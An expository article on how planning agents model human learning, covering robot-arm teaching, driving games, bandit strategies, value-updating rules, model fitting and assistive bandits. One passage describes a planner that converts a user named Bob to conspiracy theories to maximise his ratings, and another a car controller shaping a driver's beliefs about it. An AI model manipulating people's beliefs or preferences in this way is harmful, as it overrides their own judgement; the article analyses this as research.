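# Models of human learning in agents that plan to influence people

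## Modelling a person as a learner

Some robots, tutoring programs and software assistants choose their actions partly for what a person will learn from them. A tutor picks the example most likely to correct a pupil's mistake, and an autonomous car merges firmly today so that a regular commuter will give way tomorrow. Such a system, called a *planner* here, has to predict how people change with experience, using models from cognitive science, statistics and control engineering. These models make quite different assumptions about the person but share a basic structure, which a single example can show.

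*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which volunteers steered an unfamiliar robot arm by pointing an index finger in front of a webcam. The arm's hand slid over a table in the direction of the finger, but also drifted steadily to one side. People are bad at this at first. When a robotic device pushes on someone's hand during a reach, the first reaches bend into a hook, which *Catch trials in force field learning influence adaptation and consolidation* attributes to the gap between the movement the person predicted and the one they made. The errors shrink over many trials, and the usual explanation, according to *A Single-Rate Context-Dependent Learning Process Underlies Rapid Adaptation to Familiar Object Dynamics*, is that the person estimates the disturbance and corrects that estimate after each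 error.

Tian and colleagues' teaching robot averaged the person's command with its own, so the robot partly determined the motion that the person watched and learned from.

### Internal state, learning rule and choice rule

A model of this person needs an *internal state*, written θ, which stands for what they currently believe or value. Here θ is the drift they expect from the arm. It also needs a *learning rule*, a function f that turns the present state and a new observation into the next state:

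θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), observation(t))

The last part is a *choice rule*, which uses θ and the current situation to assign a probability to each possible action. The learning rule and the choice rule together make up a *learner model*.

Suppose the arm drifts 10 millimetres to the left on every reach, and the person starts out expecting no drift, so θ(0) = 0. Let the learning rule close 30 per cent of the gap between what they expected and what they saw:

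θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.3 × (observed drift − θ(t))

Without noise, the choice rule is to aim θ millimetres to the right. The first reach misses by 10 millimetres, the second by 7 and the third by 4.9.

Real reaching data fit a rule of nearly this form. *Automatic, But Not Autonomous* (Liddy, O'Bryan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 72 people who reached for targets while a cursor travelled 45 degrees off to one side, whatever their hand did. The experimenters told them to ignore the cursor, but their hands gradually turned away from it. The paper describes this change with x(n+1) = A·x(n) + b·e(n), where x is the internal state, e is the error on trial n, b is the person's sensitivity to error, and A is a number below one that lets part of the correction fade between trials. A separate equation turns x into a hand movement plus noise. The experiment is a warning for anyone designing a planner, because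 people adapted to what they saw even though they had no wish to.

For choices among separate options the standard choice rule is the *softmax*, also known as the Boltzmann rule. If the person values option k at Q(k), they choose it with probability

P(k) = exp(β·Q(k)) / Σᵢ exp(β·Q(i))

where the sum runs over all the options. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe β, the "inverse temperature", as the setting for randomness: at zero the person picks blindly, and as β grows they settle on whatever they value most. With two options worth 0.8 and 0.2 to the person, β = 1 gives the better one a probability of 0.65, and β = 5 gives it 0.95. Tian and colleagues use a continuous version, with an integral in place of the sum, in which Q is the long-run value of a steering command as the person sees it at their current θ.

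A model has to keep the two rules separate because mistakes can come from either. Someone who steers badly may misunderstand the arm, or may understand it but have an unsteady finger. More observations help the first person but do little for the second. Their behaviour can look similar, and Wilson and Collins point out that the learning rate and β each affect both how fast performance improves and how noisy it remains.

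### Putting the learner inside the planning problem

The usual framework for planning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the planner has acted, and a reward function that scores each step. Solving it means finding a *policy*, a rule that selects an action in each state, with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

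The position of the arm fails that condition, because the same person will steer differently from the same position on the first reach and on the twentieth, having learned something in between. Tian and colleagues therefore take the pair (x, θ) as the state, where x is the physical situation. At each step, the person acts according to the choice rule at the current θ, and their action and the planner's together change x. The person sees the result, and the learning rule updates θ for the next step. So something the planner did a minute ago can still affect the person's steering after the arm has moved elsewhere.

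The drifting arm shows how this affects a plan. Suppose the planner can add one push to the first reach, in the direction of the drift. Its penalty is the square of the push plus, after every reach, the square of the remaining gap between θ and the true 10 millimetres. Tian and colleagues penalise the same two things, interference with the person's command and a wrong internal model. With no push, the gaps are 7, 4.9, 3.4 and so on, and their squares add up to about 96. The best push is 3.5 millimetres. It makes the first reach worse, but the person sees a drift of 13.5 millimetres instead of 10 and revises θ further, so the total penalty falls to about 82. If the session ended after one reach, the best push would be only about 1.9 millimetres, because it would reduce only one gap.

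A planner that treated θ as a constant would find no benefit in pushing and would choose a push of zero. The planner in this example exaggerates the drift because θ is part of the state, not because anyone made exaggeration a goal. The policy that Tian and colleagues computed for real volunteers also exaggerated the drift early on.

The example assumes that the planner can read θ. In practice, the planner sees where the finger points and has to infer what the person expects. This can be modelled as a *partially observed decision process*, in which part of the state is hidden and the planner keeps a probability distribution over it, called its *belief*, which it revises as evidence comes in. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixed form for driving, in which both cars' positions are visible but the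 driver's current strategy and way of revising it are hidden. The planner now uses the choice rule both to predict what the person will do and to calculate how likely an observed action would be under each possible θ.

When part of a person's state is hidden, a robot can also act to learn about it. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a robot that slightly turns an object during a handover to learn what the person intends from how they respond. If the person is also learning, the same turn may teach them something, so the planner has to weigh both effects along with progress on the task. Exact solutions are rarely practical. One common shortcut, which Sagheb and colleagues find in several earlier methods, is to plan as if the hidden part of the state will become visible at the next step. This makes the computation manageable, but the planner then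 places no value on probing.

### Fixed, reactive and best-responding people

Many planners model the person as something simpler than a learner. The simplest model is a fixed policy, in which the person does what people in that place generally do and the planner forecasts this from past data. The forecast doesn't depend on the planner's own actions, which is a reasonable assumption for a pedestrian on the far side of the road.

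A reactive driver brakes when a car noses into their lane, but would brake the same way the tenth time because they carry nothing over from one occasion to the next. Tian and colleagues raise this point against game-based models of driving, which can predict a reaction very well without including any learning.

Those models usually also assume a *best response*, meaning that the person knows what the robot is about to do and picks the actions that maximise their total reward given that plan. When the robot moves first and the person responds, this is a *Stackelberg game*. The assumption is attractive because a planner that knows the person's reward function can compute their response without any data on how people learn. It also means that the person has nothing to learn. Sagheb and colleagues show that their model reduces to this one if the person's hidden strategy equals the robot's upcoming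 actions and the slower changes in how people respond are removed.

Whether an agent models a person as a learner matters in practice when the same situation recurs. Sagheb and colleagues tested an autonomous car that treated every meeting as a new Stackelberg game and tried to slow the human driver down. Each participant met it 36 times across a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The 45 online participants, who chose between yielding and passing, passed more often at the end than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had seldom yielded even at the start. Ten people using a steering wheel made more progress along the road in their last encounters than in their first. They had practised without the autonomous car until they scored at expert level, so better driving is unlikely to explain the change.

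The experiment had only ten drivers, and the car's aim was unusual. Still, the drivers yielded less over time, which worked against the planner, and a model without memory cannot produce such a trend. The experiment does not show which learning rule the drivers followed, because many rules would produce the same decline.

### The robot, one's own tastes, or a partner

So far θ has mostly stood for a belief about how a machine works. It can also stand for other things, and the planner's task depends on what θ represents.

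When a person is learning how the world or a robot works, there is a true value to learn. For example, the arm drifts by 10 millimetres regardless of what anyone believes. The arm's movement is the evidence, and a planner can measure its success by how close θ is to the true value.

People also learn what they themselves like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, give the example of someone trying out different ways to arrange a desk. The evidence is now how each arrangement feels, which an onlooker cannot see. The standard model is the *bandit*, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A person chooses again and again among several options, or *arms*, whose average rewards they do not know, and finds out about an arm only by trying it. A *strategy* is a rule that picks the next arm from the record of past choices and rewards. *Regret*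 is the reward lost compared with choosing the best arm every time:

regret after T rounds = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm chosen in round t. Wilson and Collins use two machines that pay out one unit with probability 0.2 and 0.8. Each pull of the worse machine costs 0.6 on average, so a person who picks at random for 1,000 rounds can expect a regret of 300, or 0.3 per round. A strategy is *consistent* if its regret per round goes to zero as the rounds go on, and random picking obviously is not. Much software that infers tastes from choices assumes something else again, a *noisily optimal* person, who already knows the best arm and misses it only through random error.

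Experience can change a person's tastes, which the bandit model treats as fixed but unknown. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this as a decision process in which the planner's action changes both the physical state and the person's θ, and θ determines how the person scores what happens. This again enlarges the state to include θ, but they argue that doing so does not settle whose judgement should count. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but seeing it changes him, and he rates each later one +100. A planner that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead. The arm example had a true drift to measure θ against, but Bob's example has no such standard.

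Finally, a person may be learning how a partner behaves. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) models a driver who repeatedly meets the same autonomous car and holds a belief about it on a scale from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive). The driver pushes ahead if they think the car is defensive and holds back if they think it is assertive. Here the person is learning about the planner's own behaviour, and accurate learning may not serve the planner's objective. The controller incurs a penalty when the driver comes to see the car as easy to exploit, and a second penalty for erratic behaviour, meant to protect the driver's trust.

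*Bayes' rule* gives the textbook way to revise a belief of this sort:

P(hypothesis | observation) = P(observation | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(observation)

Suppose a driver thinks a car is equally likely to be defensive or assertive, and that defensive cars yield 80 per cent of the time and assertive ones 20 per cent. After seeing the car yield once, the driver should put the chance that it is defensive at 0.8, and after a second time at about 0.94. Used as a learning rule, the formula describes how the person revises θ. A planner can also use it to revise its own belief about θ from what the person does. That use is sound even if the person reasons differently, as long as the planner's learner model describes how the person reasons.

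### Fitting the rules to behaviour

The numbers that somebody has to supply to the formulas, such as the 0.3 in the arm example or β in the softmax, are called *parameters*. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* distinguishes them from quantities that change on every trial, such as θ. An experiment normally gives each person a single learning rate for the whole session.

*Likelihood fitting* picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. For each candidate learning rate, the modeller runs the learning rule through the person's actual history, uses the choice rule to calculate the probability of each choice the person made, and multiplies these probabilities together. If one candidate gives three successive choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is about 0.50. A candidate that gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 has a product of 0.21, so the first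 fits better. In practice, modellers add logarithms instead, because long products become too small for a computer to store accurately. Tian and colleagues fit their model this way, estimating both the person's starting θ and the learning rule itself, which they represent with a neural network.

A good fit does not show that the estimated parameters are correct. Wilson and Collins recommend a check called *parameter recovery*, which means simulating choices with known parameters, fitting the model to them, and seeing whether the fit returns the known values. In their two-machine task, with 1,000 choices per simulated person, the fit recovered β well when its true value was between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, it recovered both β and the learning rate less well. They call this a best case because the simulated people followed the model. A robot will rarely get 1,000 choices from one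 person. Tian and colleagues pooled the data of twelve volunteers into one average learner, which makes up for having few choices from each person but assumes that all twelve learned in much the same way.

More data will not solve the further problem that θ is never observed and is linked to what people did only through the choice rule. Tian and colleagues note that if the choice rule leaves out a person's consistent bias, such as short-sightedness, the fitted learning rule will be distorted to account for it, and the planner may then influence that person in unintended ways.

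## Learning from reward: bandit strategies and value updating

A planner that deals with someone making the same choice repeatedly has to assume a rule for how that person learns from rewards. Psychologists and statisticians have proposed many such rules for bandit problems, and Chan and colleagues used five of them to simulate learners. The rules differ in what the learner has to remember, how the learner explores, and what errors the learner makes.

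One example can illustrate all of these models. Two arms, A and B, each give a reward of either 1 or 0. A person has pulled A three times, receiving 1, 0 and 1, and has never tried B.

### Strategies that need little memory

Someone who follows *win-stay-lose-shift* pulls the same arm again after a reward of 1 and otherwise switches to a different arm at random. In the example, they would stay with A after the first pull and leave it after the second. They need to remember only the last arm and its reward.

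Their characteristic mistake is to leave a good machine after bad luck, however long its record of success. With the two machines from the previous section, which pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, this person makes a fifth of their pulls on the worse machine in the long run, for a regret of 0.12 per round. That is lower than the 0.3 from picking at random, but it never shrinks, so the strategy is not consistent.

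An *ε-greedy* person picks the arm with the best average so far with probability 1 − ε, and any arm at random with probability ε. They need a running average and a count for each arm. Chan and colleagues set ε to 0.1, the value that performed best in their trials. A random pull is as likely to land on an arm that has failed fifty times as on one that the person has barely tried. On the two machines, this exploration lowers the expected reward by 0.03 per round even after the person has worked out which is better. The strategy becomes consistent if ε falls towards zero slowly enough for the person to keep trying every arm. If ε is zero from the start, a few unlucky pulls can make the person abandon the best arm permanently.

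### Strategies that keep track of uncertainty

In *Thompson sampling*, the person holds a probability distribution over each arm's average reward. Before every choice, they draw one value at random from each distribution and pull the arm with the highest draw. For arms that pay 1 or 0, they only need to remember the number of wins and losses on each. If they start by treating every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after rewards of 1, 0 and 1 from A, they expect A to pay 0.6 on average and still know nothing about B. Their draw for A exceeds their draw for B with probability 0.6. The person explores less as the distributions narrow, but in the early rounds they may abandon a good arm because of one low draw.

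The *upper-credible-limit* strategy replaces the random draw with deliberate optimism. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2013), in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, define it for rewards that follow a bell curve. In round t the person scores each arm i by

U(i) = μ(i) + σ(i) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(K·t))

and picks the highest score. Here μ(i) is their estimate of the arm's average reward and σ(i) is their uncertainty about it. K is an adjustable constant, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The score is a value that the arm's true average is unlikely to exceed, and the required confidence rises with t. The same idea works for arms that pay 1 or 0. With K = 4, the confidence level for the fourth choice in the example is about 94 per cent, and the limits are 0.89 for A and 0.94 for B. The person therefore tries B, because it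 could still turn out to be better. To allow for human inconsistency, Reverdy and colleagues also give a version that passes the scores through a softmax. The strategy goes wrong when someone starts with a false belief and holds it confidently, because σ is then too small to make them check.

Theorists treat the *Gittins index* as the ideal and compare other strategies with it. It gives each arm a score that includes the value of what the person could learn from pulling it. Picking the arm with the highest score is optimal for someone who will go on choosing indefinitely and discounts later rewards at a steady rate. If A has one win and one loss and B is untried, both have an expected average of 0.5, but B gets the higher index because the person has more to learn about it. Gittins introduced the index in 1979, according to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed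 Bandit* (2015), and much of the later work was a search for strategies that are easier to compute. Because the index is hard to compute, people probably don't calculate it in their heads.

### Value updating

The commonest rule in psychology keeps one number per arm and corrects it after each pull:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

This is the rule from the drifting robot arm example, except that Q, the value the person places on an option, replaces the expected drift, and the reward r replaces the observed drift. The gap r − Q is the *prediction error*, and α is the *learning rate*. Psychologists call this update the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and models that combine it with a softmax are often called *Q-learning*.

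With α = 0.3 and a starting value of 0, the rewards 1, 0 and 1 take Q to 0.3, then 0.21, then 0.447. The last value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights of 0.3 on the latest, 0.21 on the one before and 0.147 on the first. Order therefore matters, and the rewards 1, 1 and 0 leave Q at 0.357 even though their average is the same. Giving recent rewards more weight is useful when an arm's average reward changes over time. When it doesn't, the extra weight causes errors because Q keeps moving with every lucky or unlucky pull. Q also cannot distinguish an arm the person has never tried from one that has repeatedly given no reward, so all exploration has to come from the randomness of the choice rule.

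The table shows the probability at each point in the example that the person pulls A next. The ε-greedy and value-updating learners start with a value of zero for B, and the softmax uses β = 5.

| Strategy | After 1 | After 1, 0 | After 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ε-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Upper credible limit, no noise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
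| Value updating with softmax | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The middle column separates the strategies most clearly, and the person in the example pulled A a third time. Strict win-stay-lose-shift gives that choice a probability of zero, so a single such choice rules it out. To fit the strategy to real people, a modeler has to add some chance that they deviate from it.

Modellers often extend value updating in two ways. The first is to add a *perseveration* term, a bonus in the softmax for whichever arm the person chose last, regardless of its reward. A bonus of 1 would raise the last figure in the table from 0.90 to 0.96. The second is to use separate learning rates for rewards that are better and worse than expected. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, the values in the example become 0.3, 0.27 and 0.489, because the disappointing reward lowers the person's estimate only slightly.

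### What people do

Reverdy and colleagues had 326 people each make 90 choices among 100 squares on a grid, where neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. They then checked which of three curves best described each person's accumulated regret. The curve was a straight line for 59 per cent of people, meaning that they lost about as much per choice at the end as at the start. It was logarithmic, the slowest growth theoretically achievable, for 22 per cent, and in between for the other 19 per cent. The curves were indistinguishable for roughly the first 30 choices.

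Reverdy and colleagues could make the upper-credible-limit strategy produce either linear or logarithmic regret by changing a simulated learner's starting beliefs and randomness. This is fairly weak support for the strategy, since a simulated learner can have the same regret curve as a person while choosing quite different arms. Earlier experiments that they review give better support. In those experiments, people gave extra value to arms they knew little about, and both this bonus and the randomness of their choices depended on how long the game would last. Neither win-stay-lose-shift nor plain value updating accounts for either effect.

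People also differ in the strategies they use. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) reanalysed data from 44 people who each played 20 two-armed bandit games of ten rounds. Thompson sampling described a large fraction of them well, while others seemed to mix several strategies. A planner that assumes everyone uses the same strategy will therefore be wrong about some of its users.

People sometimes do the opposite of what value updating predicts. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) asked 101 people to press one of two buttons for snacks. A third had unipolar depression, a third had bipolar disorder, and the rest were healthy. The better button gave a snack on 8 to 25 per cent of presses, depending on the block, and the other on 5 per cent. Healthy people and those with unipolar depression were less likely to repeat a press that had just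 earned a snack than one that had not. Ordinary Q-learning cannot produce this pattern with any parameters, since a reward always raises the value of the button that earned it. Adding perseveration improved the model's predictions but did not reproduce the pattern.

People in the experiment still favoured the better button overall, because their tendency to switch after a reward weakened as the rewards from that button added up. Simulated Q-learners also favoured it, so comparing only success rates would not have revealed any problem with the model.

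The correction itself may not be proportional to the error. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, showed people one phone after another from a factory and asked each time how likely the next phone was to work. People therefore reported their internal state directly, with no choice rule in between. A search algorithm then looked for the simplest equation that described how the reports changed. With 455 people it found

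change in Q = 0.11·r − 0.24·Q²

and with another 177 people, for whom the true rate moved about more, it found the same form with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.17. (The paper prints the next value of Q on the left-hand side, but the stable point it derives follows only if the left-hand side is the change in Q.)

Under this equation, someone who puts the chance at 0.8 and then sees a working phone lowers their estimate to about 0.76, whereas ordinary updating with α = 0.3 would raise it to 0.86. Reports in the first study stop rising at about 0.68, no matter how many phones work. LaFollette and colleagues did find that people with high expectations tended to lower them after a success. Part of that drop could be regression to the mean, since a report that is high by chance is usually followed by a lower one.

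The quadratic equation explained 20 per cent of the variation in the first study, compared with 14 per cent for the ordinary rule, but the gap was only 2 percentage points in the second study. It also did better than a version of value updating with separate learning rates for good and bad news. The exact form of the equation is not settled. LaFollette and colleagues improved the fit for most people by letting the exponent vary from person to person, and it averaged about 1.5 instead of 2.

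Their more persuasive test used nine datasets published by other researchers, in which people chose between options. They replaced the ordinary updating rule in each original model with the quadratic one and refitted the coefficients. After a penalty for extra parameters, the fit improved in eight of the nine datasets, though by widely varying amounts. The exception was a task in which people had to decide whether to respond at all.

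### Networks and programs fitted to choices

A modeller can train a *recurrent neural network* instead of writing a rule by hand. The network carries a set of numbers from one trial to the next, in place of Q, and training determines how each new choice and reward changes them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained such a network on everyone in a group except one person, then predicted that person's choices. The next-best model was a logistic regression on past choices and rewards, which also predicted better than Q-learning. The network's average negative log-probability of the choices was lower than the regression's by 0.07 for healthy people, 0.11 for those with unipolar depression and 0.13 for those with bipolar disorder. If these are averages per choice, the network assigned about 7, 11 and 14 per cent more probability than the regression to the button people pressed.

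Part of the gain came from a habit the hand-built models had missed. Many of the patients alternated between the buttons in runs of matching length, such as one press on the left followed by one on the right, and so on. Neither the regression nor an enlarged Q-learning model could reproduce the longer runs.

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses networks small enough to plot, often with only one to four units, because large networks predict well but are hard to interpret. It tests the small networks on three human tasks with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants, who each made 150 to 200 choices. Networks with two to four units predicted better than every hand-built model that tracked the same number of changing quantities, and those with 5 to 20 units did best. Some of the improvements were "numerically modest".

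Even a network with only one or two units has about 40 to 80 parameters, while a typical hand-built model has 2 to 10. When Ji-An and colleagues trained a tiny network on a single subject's data, it did worse than the simpler models until it had between 500 and 3,000 trials. They then trained a large network on all subjects' data and trained a small one to imitate its predictions for one individual. In a task with mice, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. That is still more choices than most robots will observe from a new user, but a planner with records from many earlier users could use the method.

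The small networks also suggested specific changes to the hand-built rules. In one monkey's data, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in standard models of forgetting. Adding this one feature to ordinary value updating made its predictions almost as accurate as the network's. For people choosing among four arms with changing payoffs, a reward sometimes lowered the value of the arms they had not chosen.

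*Program search* produces the rule as readable code. A language model proposes changes to a short program that predicts choices, a computer scores each version against human data, and the best versions are used to start the next round. Castro and colleagues built one such system, CogFunSearch, in 2025. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) argue in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that such systems put too much weight on fit. Their own system also rejects programs that use information the person could not have had, and removes redundant parameters.

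They tested it on data from 386 people choosing among three options, one of which gave a reward 80 per cent of the time until the best option changed. Value updating with two learning rates scored 76.1 on a measure that combines misfit with a penalty for complexity, where lower is better. Searches that started from a blank template averaged 70.6, and those that started from the value-updating model averaged 74.5. At least one of the latter ended slightly worse than the model it started from. The same data and method therefore led to different programs depending on the starting point.

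### Whether good prediction reveals the rule

A model can predict people's choices well without representing how they learn from reward. In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022) trained a network on the choices of 617 people playing the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and gradually discover that two of them lose money. The network received only each player's previous choices, not their wins or losses. It still predicted the players' gradual shift towards the better decks, as did a simple statistical extrapolation of past choices. Such a model would be useless to a planner, because changing the rewards would not change the prediction until the person had already reacted.

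A subtler failure is that a program can score well by using the outcome of a trial to "predict" the choice that came before it. The first check in Kwon and colleagues' system tests for this by scrambling the later data and seeing whether earlier predictions change. Without the check, the programs they found broke such constraints more often, and the programs' parameters were less consistently related to separate measures of the same people's thinking.

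The flexibility that makes networks accurate also limits what their accuracy can establish. Ji-An and colleagues trained small networks on simulated learners, some of which used value updating and others Bayesian inference, and the networks matched the true model's predictions in both cases. So the fact that a network fits a person well leaves open which of these rules the person follows. The evidence has to come from examining how its internal numbers respond to each reward, and then testing the pattern in a simpler model, as they did with the monkey. (Different parameter values within a single rule can also fit equally well, a problem for a later section.)

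The choice of updating rule can also change conclusions about how much people plan ahead. One of the nine datasets that LaFollette and colleagues reanalysed came from a study of whether people plan ahead more when the stakes are high. The original analysis used the ordinary updating rule and found no difference, but with the quadratic rule, the same choices indicated that people planned ahead less at high stakes. A planner that estimated someone's foresight from their choices could likewise reach the wrong conclusion if it assumed the wrong rule.

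Planners also need more from a model than psychologists usually do, because the rewards they schedule to steer someone may create sequences that never occurred in the data. Dezfouli and colleagues explored this by feeding their trained networks artificial histories. After six presses on the right and then a left, a right and a left, the networks trained on the two patient groups kept alternating, while the one trained on healthy people settled on a single button. This difference matches habits seen in the original data, but no participant was given that exact history, so the simulated result is still an untested prediction about people.

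## Assisting a person who is still finding out what they like

Suppose a robot moves the furniture for the person in the earlier example, who is trying out ways to arrange a desk. The robot can't observe how a layout feels to the person, only what they ask for next. Chan and colleagues modeled this situation as a two-player bandit problem, the *assistive multi-armed bandit*. They simulated the person using the strategies from the previous section.

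Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, using all the pulls and rewards they have seen so far.
2. The robot pulls an arm, which can be the suggested one or any other.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave.

The robot never sees the reward. It has to choose arms based on the person's suggestions and its own past pulls. Regret depends only on the arms the robot pulls, so a bad suggestion adds no regret if the robot overrules it.

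If the person asks for layout A and the robot sets up B, the person tries a layout they would not have chosen. If they then ask for B, the robot has some reason to think that B went well. One choice by the robot can therefore both teach the person and give the robot evidence about what they like.

The robot can always do as well as the person would alone, because it can pull whichever arm they suggest. But if the person starts out knowing nothing about the arms, the pair cannot beat the best solo strategy, because the robot can never have more information about the rewards than an ordinary bandit player would.

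### Watching without helping

A simpler problem is to infer someone's preferences by watching them choose, without interfering. Chan and colleagues call this the *inverse bandit*. A learner can be more informative to watch than an expert. The expert always pulls the best arm, which shows that the other arms are worse but not by how much. A learner who gives up on one arm after five pulls and another after fifty provides some evidence of how much worse each one is.

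Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, proved a limit on what an observer can learn from a learner's choices. If the learner pulls a worse arm n times on average, the observer's expected error about that arm's reward is at least 1/(16√n) in at least one of two similar bandits. Even someone who saw the rewards would have only n noisy samples of that arm on average. Strategies that explore little have low regret, but they give an observer less information about the worse arms.

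Besides exploring, the person has to make choices that respond to the rewards. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who pulls arms at random for a fixed trial period and then stays with the one that did best. An observer can tell from these choices which arm did best, but not by how much.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, estimate the learner's current beliefs about the arms instead of the true rewards. Their method applies to strategies that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on each arm's estimated value and uncertainty. An observer who knows the learner's starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards can calculate the current uncertainty from the number of pulls, then infer the differences in estimated value from the choice probabilities.

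In one version, the probability of choosing an arm is Φ((μ − κ)/σ), where μ is the learner's estimate of the arm's value, σ is their uncertainty, κ makes the probabilities add up to one, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If two arms both have σ = 0.1 and are chosen with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the learner must think the first arm is better by about 0.17. An error of half a percentage point in the probabilities changes this difference by less than 0.004. When the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the same error can change it by 0.05. The learner's beliefs are therefore hard to recover once the learner has nearly settled on an arm. Petriconi and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data.

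A planner needs to estimate the person's internal state in this way, but doing so doesn't reduce regret. A passive observer also has to wait for the person to try an arm, whereas an assisting robot can pull it for them.

### Which learners a robot can help

The easiest person to help is one who isn't learning at all. A noisily optimal person suggests the best arm more often than any other, with the same probabilities in every round, so the robot can simply pull the arm they have suggested most often. Some early slips may mislead it. But the chance that a worse arm still leads the count after t rounds shrinks exponentially with t, and these chances add up to a finite total however long the game lasts. Chan and colleagues derive the bound

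expected regret ≤ Σᵢ (μ* − μ(i)) / (√f* − √f(i))²

where the sum runs over the worse arms, and f* and f(i) are the probabilities that the person suggests the best arm and arm i. For the two machines that pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a person who suggests the better one 95 per cent of the time, the total regret stays below about 1.1, even over a million rounds. If the person is right only 60 per cent of the time, the limit is about 30. No strategy for an ordinary bandit has such a guarantee, because its regret must keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds on some bandits.

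The arm that a learner suggests most often may just be one that gave high rewards early on. Chan and colleagues show how a robot can help a person whose most frequent suggestion is the arm with the best average reward so far. The robot reserves certain rounds for each arm in advance and pulls that arm whatever the person suggests. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. The reserved rounds never stop, but they become rarer. With two arms, for example, the robot could reserve rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for A, and the round after each of those for B. Each arm would then get about 100 reserved pulls in the first 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 in the first million, so the share of reserved rounds would fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

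The reserved rounds make the pair consistent. The person sees every arm repeatedly, so their averages approach the true ones and they eventually suggest the best arm most often. These later suggestions outnumber the early mistakes, so the best arm ends up with the highest count in the robot's tally. Without the reserved rounds, the same counting rule can leave a greedy learner permanently stuck on a worse arm, as a later section explains.

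The robot doesn't need to know the rewards or the person's exact strategy for this to work. However, consistency is a weak guarantee. On the two machines, the reserved pulls of the worse arm alone would reduce the total reward by 600 units over a million rounds. The result also guarantees nothing about a game of fifty rounds.

Win-stay-lose-shift does badly alone, but Chan and colleagues prove that with a robot's help, its regret can be as low as that of the best possible bandit strategy, provided that rewards are always 1 or 0. Suppose the robot pulls arm B. If the person suggests B next, B must have given a reward of 1, and if they suggest any other arm, it must have given 0. Since each suggestion reveals the previous reward, the robot can apply the optimal strategy as if it had seen the rewards itself, whether or not that strategy agrees with the person's suggestion.

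The person's strategy doesn't have to be sensible. Someone who always suggested one arm after a reward and another after a failure would be just as easy to help, though they would choose terribly without the robot. But the proof requires the person to follow the rule without error. If they broke it one time in ten, some of their suggestions would mislead the robot about the rewards, and it would need extra pulls to average out the mistakes.

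### How much a suggestion reveals

*Mutual information* measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit here is the bit. Identifying the best of N equally likely arms takes log₂ N bits, which is 2 bits for four arms. Chan and colleagues prove that if the robot's chance of pulling a worse arm in round t is at most f(t), then

I(best arm; suggestions up to round t) ≥ (1 − f(t)) × log₂ N − 1

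With four arms, the robot can achieve an error rate of 10 per cent only if the suggestions carry at least 0.8 bits about which arm is best, because it has no other evidence about the rewards. This bound is loose. Chan and colleagues derive it from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to missing information, and then simplify it. Before the simplification, the minimum in this example is about 1.4 bits. For two arms, the simplified bound is never above zero, so it rules nothing out.

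The person can pass on only what they have seen, so their suggestions must carry enough information about the pulls and rewards they observed. The robot's choices affect what the person sees. If the robot always pulls the arm that currently looks best, the person may see too little of the other arms to reveal anything about them. Chan and colleagues conclude that a robot this simple cannot reach the logarithmic regret of the best solo strategies.

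The bound also helps explain why someone who learns well alone may be hard to help. Suppose a person keeps running averages and has seen arm A pay 20 times out of 25. They will probably stay with A whether or not the next pull pays, so the robot can't tell which happened. If they use Thompson sampling, a switch to another arm may mean that the last pull failed, or only that they drew an unusual value. Ignoring one bad result and exploring at random are both reasonable for someone playing alone, but they make it harder for the robot to infer what rewards the person has seen.

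### Simulated teams

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas only on simulated learners. Chan, the lead author, reviewed the paper years later in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He thought that even a simple application to human data would have made the paper much stronger, and he worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting.

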